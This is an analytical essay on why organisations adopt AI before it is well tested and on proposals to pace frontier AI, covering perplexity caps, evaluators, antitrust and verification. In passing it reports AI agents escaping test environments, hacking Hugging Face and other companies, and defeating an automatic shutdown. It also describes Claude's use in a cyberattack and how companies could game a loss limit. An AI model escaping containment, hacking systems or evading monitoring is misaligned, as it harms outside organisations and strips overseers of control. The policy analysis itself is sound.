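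In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, developing products, and changing how people and organizations work, which takes time. Factories, for example, took decades to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize production around it.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior to make decisions about them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems used simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complicated models can fail in ways that are hard to notice. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate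 in Epic's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it detected were ones doctors had already found.

The sepsis tool also counts against the argument, since hospitals bought it before anyone had found the fault. Serious mistakes make a buyer careful only if the buyer can see them and bears the loss. Self-driving cars meet both conditions well. Albergotti notes that a single accident ended Uber's autonomous driving program and that another ended the robotaxi service of General Motors' Cruise in San Francisco. But a company that rejects good job applicants because of faulty software may never find out, and the applicants bear most of the loss.

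The survey figures are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument but don't prove it. One reason software companies use AI more than most may be that they can test code by running it, but they also employ more people who know how to use AI. AI has improved a great deal since the essay appeared, and adoption, though slow in 2026, could be faster by 2028. For now, though, most businesses can wait for a better-tested product without losing much.

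### Defenders who can't choose when to start

Computer security is different because attackers can adopt a new tool whether or not their targets are ready for it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. The group got into only a few of them, and Claude sometimes invented login details that didn't work. Such errors do an attacker little harm, since it can try again, while a defender's faulty tool may shut down the systems it was meant to protect.

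Suppose a defender can switch on a new AI tool now, with a 20 percent chance of causing an outage, or test it for 30 days and reduce that chance to 5 percent. The tool would stop attackers who otherwise have a 2 percent chance of getting in each day. If the defender waits, the chance of a break-in during testing is 45 percent, so waiting is worthwhile only if a break-in would cost less than a third as much as an outage. If the attackers' daily chance is 0.1 percent, the chance of a break-in during testing is only 3 percent, and the defender should test first unless a break-in would cost at least five times as much as an outage.

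This is why Danzig's "perishable" advantage puts so much pressure on defenders. Better hacking models, such as OpenAI's Astra, raise attackers' daily chance of success. The right amount of testing therefore shrinks as attackers improve, even if the defender's own tool is no safer than before.

A defender in the middle of an attack may have to use whatever is available. Fortune reported in July 2026 that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-source model during that month's attack by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on American models had hampered its defense. Those safeguards had a good purpose, since a request to analyze an attack can look much like a request to carry one out. But in this case they led a defender to switch models in an emergency, when it had little time to examine the new one.

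Haste can also do damage without any attack. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company distributed such updates quickly to keep up with new threats, and a bug in its checking software let the faulty file through. It later began releasing these updates in stages, so that a fault would reach fewer machines before someone noticed. Defenders can also introduce AI tools gradually, by starting with a few machines or by letting the tool recommend repairs without making them.

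It is hard to find figures on how many defenders adopted AI before they were comfortable with it. The attacks are well documented, but the strength of the pressure on a typical company is mostly inferred from them.

### AI companies as their own first customers

An AI company can begin using a model internally long before it has finished testing it for release. Some release tests check whether customers could misuse the model, for example to get help with weapons, and these seem less urgent when the only users are employees. The company can also withdraw a model from internal use without breaking a contract, and its staff learn about the model's faults by working with it. Rivals don't see how long a company waits, so each may suspect that the others aren't waiting at all.

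A model that speeds up research also helps to build its successor. Suppose a new model makes research 50 percent faster, and the next model would take six months of work at the old pace. A company that uses the new model immediately finishes in four months. A company that tests it for two months first does two months of work at the old pace and needs another 2.7 months for the rest, so it finishes about 20 days later. If this happens with each generation, the company that tests first is two months behind after three generations. Anthropic's new 14-day wait would delay it by only about five days per generation in this example.

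The gain in speed is uncertain. In an experiment that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterward believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. Those tools are far behind today's, so the result is little evidence of what current models can do, but it shows that developers can misjudge their own speed. Belief in a large gain is enough to create pressure, even if the gain isn't real.

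For some time, companies have had stronger models in-house than on sale. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and that it would not release anything with that ability for several months. The gap can be shorter, as with Astra, which OpenAI had for at least the 27 days between warning that the model might be Critical and releasing it to the public. These dates show how long the gaps lasted but not how much stronger the in-house models were, since outsiders rarely get to test unreleased models.

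Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at GovAI, think that the models inside AI companies often lack important protections. At a September 29 briefing in Washington, Chan said that these models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). He called this "potentially a factor" in recent incidents but did not name one. He also thought that the evaluations companies publish before a release might not reflect how they had actually used the model.

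OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged part of this. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic said its Claude models had been running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. But both statements are about tests of hacking ability, so they don't show that researchers use unprotected models for everyday work.

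Other evidence on everyday use is mixed. OpenAI's own rules require safeguards before large-scale internal use of a High-level model. In the September 20 escape, the company's monitoring worked but its automatic shutdown did not. Chan had just written a paper on AI that speeds up its own development, with coauthors including OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic cofounder. He is therefore a critic with ties to both companies, though his coauthors did not necessarily share his view of the safeguards.

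### Which users are under the most pressure?

| Users | What waiting costs | Reward for going first | Who else bears the failures | Evidence of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Slower work on the next model | Possibly large, because gains build on each other | Outsiders such as Hugging Face | Company statements, mostly after accidents |
| Armed forces | Little against Iran, perhaps a lot against an equal | Unknown | Civilians | The Pentagon's own orders and GAO's audit |
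| Most businesses | Little so far | Small on average | Customers, patients, job applicants | Repeated surveys |

AI companies probably face the strongest pressure. They meet all three conditions for forced adoption, and outsiders can't easily see when they give in to it. Armed forces come second and ordinary businesses last, although a business defending itself against AI-assisted hackers may face as much pressure as an AI company.

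The evidence is best for businesses, because several organizations regularly measure business use of AI. For armed forces, there are unusually frank official documents, but they come almost entirely from one country and show what leaders have ordered more clearly than what rivals have forced on them. The evidence is weakest for AI companies, so ranking them as under the most pressure depends partly on reasoning about incentives. Records of when each company began using a model internally, and which safeguards it had in place that day, would test that reasoning.

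Armed forces could become the users under the most pressure in a war between countries with similar AI. Each side would lose soldiers while it waited for test results, and neither could be sure how long the other had waited.

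## Can law or agreement slow AI developers together?

A company that delays a model on its own may lose customers and staff to rivals that don't. If every company has to wait, each loses much less. Compulsory approval protects careful drug makers in this way. In December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States formally required such approval for frontier AI models, though the US government had forced one developer to withdraw two such models.

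### Europe can act after a release

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must test for large-scale risks, reduce them, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict the model's access to the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026).

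The Act doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model. The Commission has to find a reason to act against a model, so it can cut a release short more easily than it can delay one. A company might still hold back a European launch until it had settled the Commission's doubts. The fine may not deter a company, since 3 percent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of sales and an early launch could be worth more than that. Losing the European market would cost the company far more than the fine.

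The first serious case may concern testing rather than a release. In December, Reuters summarized a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act exempts research, including this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission can recall a finished model but has little authority over the testing stage, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

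### California and New York ask for disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it, and normally have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

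New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither law lets an official hold back a model. At most, they require a company to finish its paperwork before release. Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, which would probably break California law today. SB 53 also legally binds a company to its own framework, but only weakly, because the company can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore still withdraw a commitment, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

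Anthropic supported both laws. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the worst risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. Disclosure would supply the evidence for stricter rules later, and by the time of the essay he thought those rules were due.

### Washington's voluntary system

That month an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not require licensing. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.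 Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government's actions amount to licensing in practice.

Giving officials 30 days of early access need not delay a release if the company is still testing the model, although a late change would leave them with an outdated version. But while this country has the least formal system, its government has interfered most directly with releases, taking two models off the market for 19 days. A company therefore has good reason to treat the government's next request as an order.

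But it is a poor substitute for compulsory approval. Frances Kelsey had to tell Merrell what was missing from its application for thalidomide, and Merrell could in principle supply it. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework in early November 2026. Developers can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen, and the public can't tell whether officials acted for safety or for some other reason. This matters because the same government has been in court with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

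Amodei's June essay proposed a more regular system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo outside testing for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release, but only for those risks and with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". A public agency could do the testing, or private firms that the government authorizes and inspects. Using private firms would need care, since the FAA relied on Boeing's own employees to examine much of the 737 MAX.

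### Amodei's three steps

By September, Amodei no longer thought that checking finished models was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that the July attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. So he proposed pacing AI development in three steps.

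The first step is for every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, who would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to this step on its own and asked governments to require it of other companies. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The last step is for democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

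Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to act as deceptive or runaway agents, and researchers could have learned little about such agents by studying them. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

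Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed pacing. Their support is useful, but it is little evidence that any of them will slow down. In the earlier example, firms A and B both prefer a world in which both test, so each can sincerely recommend testing and then deploy early. By October, Altman was briefing OpenAI's staff on three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

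### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and six technology executives signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies:

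- systems that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking anything it shouldn't
- an internal team that checks whether those systems work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord acknowledges that legislation may eventually make sense, but it creates no legal requirements or penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

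These terms don't limit how fast a company may develop AI, but they cover both training and release, which neither state law does to the same extent. The outside auditor resembles a milder form of Amodei's first step. The promise to meet may matter most. Altman later presented OpenAI's proposal for a shared measure of progress as a way to carry out that promise.

Amodei still wanted a law, and in November he outlined five principles for one. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits on recursive self-improvement and pace the frontier as a whole. Only these last two principles would slow companies down, and legislators would need to know what to measure to write them into law.

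### Perplexity, with a small example

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested an answer in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Suppose a test passage has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64. Perplexity is the fourth root of 64 (fourth because there are four tokens), or about 2.83. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 would have a perplexity of 1.58, and a model that predicted every token perfectly would have a perplexity of 1.

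Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which is 1.04 for the first model and 0.46 for the second. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a sample of the company's own code, according to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026).

Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on November 30 Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each increase. They would loosen the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They do not consider alignment enough, because a perfectly aligned system far beyond human understanding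 "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

Perplexity is an attractive measure of how fast AI is advancing because it can keep falling after models reach the top score on ordinary tests. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins and before anyone uses the model, so a limit would also apply to models used only inside the company. Perplexity also reflects better training methods, whereas a cap on computing power would miss a discovery that let a company train the same model with half the computers.

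OpenAI's figures suggest that a limit on pretraining loss would soon start to restrict development. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, finds that the company's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A model would have taken 27 months to reach a limit 0.05 below the current best at the old rate, but would take less than four at the new one. The trend rests on 13 models and a small sample of code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is partly an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that it is but doesn't rule it out.

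### Kaplan's three objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, welcomed the idea of shared measures, and argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out his three objections.

Loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable. OpenAI's own chart supports Kaplan on this point. Mowshowitz points out that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years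 apart. A cap set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed most of what OpenAI achieved until late 2025.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to cheat. A company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, and it would pass every limit. Subtler tricks would also work, such as giving a probability of one in a million to just one token in every hundred, which could raise the loss by about 0.14, most of a year's progress at OpenAI's recent rate.

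His last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers the riskier stage for alignment. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a related warning from Anthropic that companies could build up a store of better training methods while they wait, and that AI could then leap ahead when the limit was lifted or somebody broke it.

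Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence of how much a limit would slow progress. It looks at open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52 percent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier as a whole, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading companies, a year's progress at the current pace would take about 23 months under a cap, with a range of 16 to 34. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, because companies under a cap would put far more effort into whatever the cap didn't restrict.

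Larsen and colleagues accept most of this criticism and still favor a limit. A store of unused methods is harmful only if the later leap does more harm than the delay did good, and regulators could release the store gradually by raising the limit in small steps. They expect auditors to notice the worst cheating by reading a company's training code and data, then training the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. Kaplan would still track loss, along with a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

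Companies can be compared fairly easily by measuring their models' loss per character rather than per token, since models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 100-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 20, but one divides it into 25 tokens and the other into 20. Their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, but both have a loss per character of 0.2. The test text is a bigger problem because OpenAI used private code, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could put together a shared set without much trouble.

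One good effect of the exchange so far is that OpenAI, and Anthropic 12 days later, published figures that help competitors judge where each company stands.

### Would an agreement be legal?

American competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to delay better products could easily be one. A safety pause would be hard for outsiders to distinguish from a cartel, because customers would wait longer and the companies' current models would keep their value.

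A safety motive may not protect an agreement among AI developers from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional engineering society's rule that barred members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless and dangerous work. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition, and judges could not make an exception whenever competition seemed harmful. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

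Companies could instead adopt the same limits separately, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal. This is legally safer, but a court can still infer an agreement if rivals discuss the limits and then act alike. *Coordinated pausing*, an earlier GovAI paper by Alaga and Schuett, describes several versions of a joint pause after any developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. In one version a single auditor would test every developer's models, and in another the law would require the pause. It too names competition law as a major obstacle.

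A legal duty would remove most of the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring. A narrower option is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defense and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. Nobody has tested whether a limit on AI progress would qualify. The White House accord gives the companies a reason to meet but no such protection. Competition law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private deal, but only a modest one if the government wants the deal.

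### Who would check?

Satellites can find a large data center, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Without inspectors, each company would have to trust what its rivals say about how they use their chips. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a joint slowdown is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress.

Embedded evaluators are the best reply so far. Someone with an employee's access could see when a training run started, measure the loss on a shared text and notice if the company had altered its training to spoil the score. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, but an evaluator invited by a company depends on that company's goodwill, as METR did when it investigated OpenAI. Amodei's proposed law would remove this dependence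 if it also settled who chose and paid the evaluators.

Evaluators who have access to a company may also fail to get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had seen many of the problems but had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix them. An evaluator at an AI company would need the authority to stop a training run, or a quick way to reach someone who had it.

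Verification between countries is much harder. In September 2026, the United States and China set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it, but each side chooses what to report. *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a Toda Peace Institute response to Amodei's June essay, recommends building on decades of arms control, in which hostile governments learned to inspect each other. It proposes starting a United Nations process on verification before the next big advance and giving a body with broader membership the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. The broader membership would answer the complaint that a few rich democracies were deciding for everyone, but the process would take years, and Amodei was worried about the next 6 to 12 months.

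### How long is the lead over China?

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, objects that slowing down helps America's adversaries. If Chinese developers kept going, the world might still get equally capable AI, but from less careful or more hostile developers.

The American lead is short enough to take this concern seriously. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best models on public sale. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so their true lead is probably longer.

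If American developers halved their speed and Chinese developers kept theirs, the Chinese developers would catch up by half a month every month. But their progress may depend partly on American progress. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people who knew the Chinese developers called it one reason among several. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy and might slow too, by, say, a quarter.

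| Lead at the start | Followers catch up after, at full speed | Followers catch up after, if they slow by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6.5 months | 13 months | 26 months |

Developers moving at half speed take 26 months to do 13 months' work, so half of each period is extra time for safety. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but only the most favorable case in the table provides at least one year before the followers catch up. He would lengthen the lead with export controls on advanced chips. These might well help, but a company or government that wanted two years would still need China to slow down.

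Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project and one of Larsen's coauthors, therefore thinks domestic pacing isn't enough without an international deal. He and Sacks agree that a unilateral slowdown can't last, but Sacks would keep going and Lifland would negotiate. Lifland has the stronger case if the main danger is losing control of AI, since an American system that escaped its makers would be no safer for having come first. Sacks's case is much stronger if the main danger is what a hostile government would do with AI that works. China's government has its own interest in controlling AI. Since 2023 it has required public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch, though mainly to police what they say.

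Open-weight models complicate any deal because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards. If a limit bound only the leading closed developers, something similar to their models would be freely available within a few months. That delay has some value, since a bank that learns in June what closed models can do to its software has until September, or perhaps the new year, to repair it. But limits on dangerous capabilities would eventually have to cover whoever publishes the weights.

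### Who gains from a limit, and who sets it?

Sacks also suspects a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Amodei's own argument lends this suspicion some support. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", an arrangement that would suit a market leader very well.

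The suspicion fits some proposals better than others. Compulsory testing has a large fixed cost. If it came to $20 million a model, a company with $20 billion in revenue would barely notice, while one with $50 million might give up. Amodei's threshold of computing power is meant to exempt small developers, though a start-up aiming for the frontier would still cross it. A cap on capability, by contrast, binds the leaders first and lets everyone else catch up, so a company that only wanted to protect its position would have no good reason to propose one.

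David Karpf, who studies politics and technology at George Washington University, argues that companies should not set their own pace at all, because the public bears so much of the risk. Amodei agrees that society must have a say and has asked for legislation. Until a legislature acts, though, companies set the pace whether they race or hold back, so Karpf's argument does not favor racing.

His objection applies more strongly to the design of the limits. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers could cross a limit when their understanding of AI behavior reached a concrete milestone. Whoever chose the milestone and decided when a company had reached it would control the speed of the whole industry. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki doesn't specify who would make these decisions.
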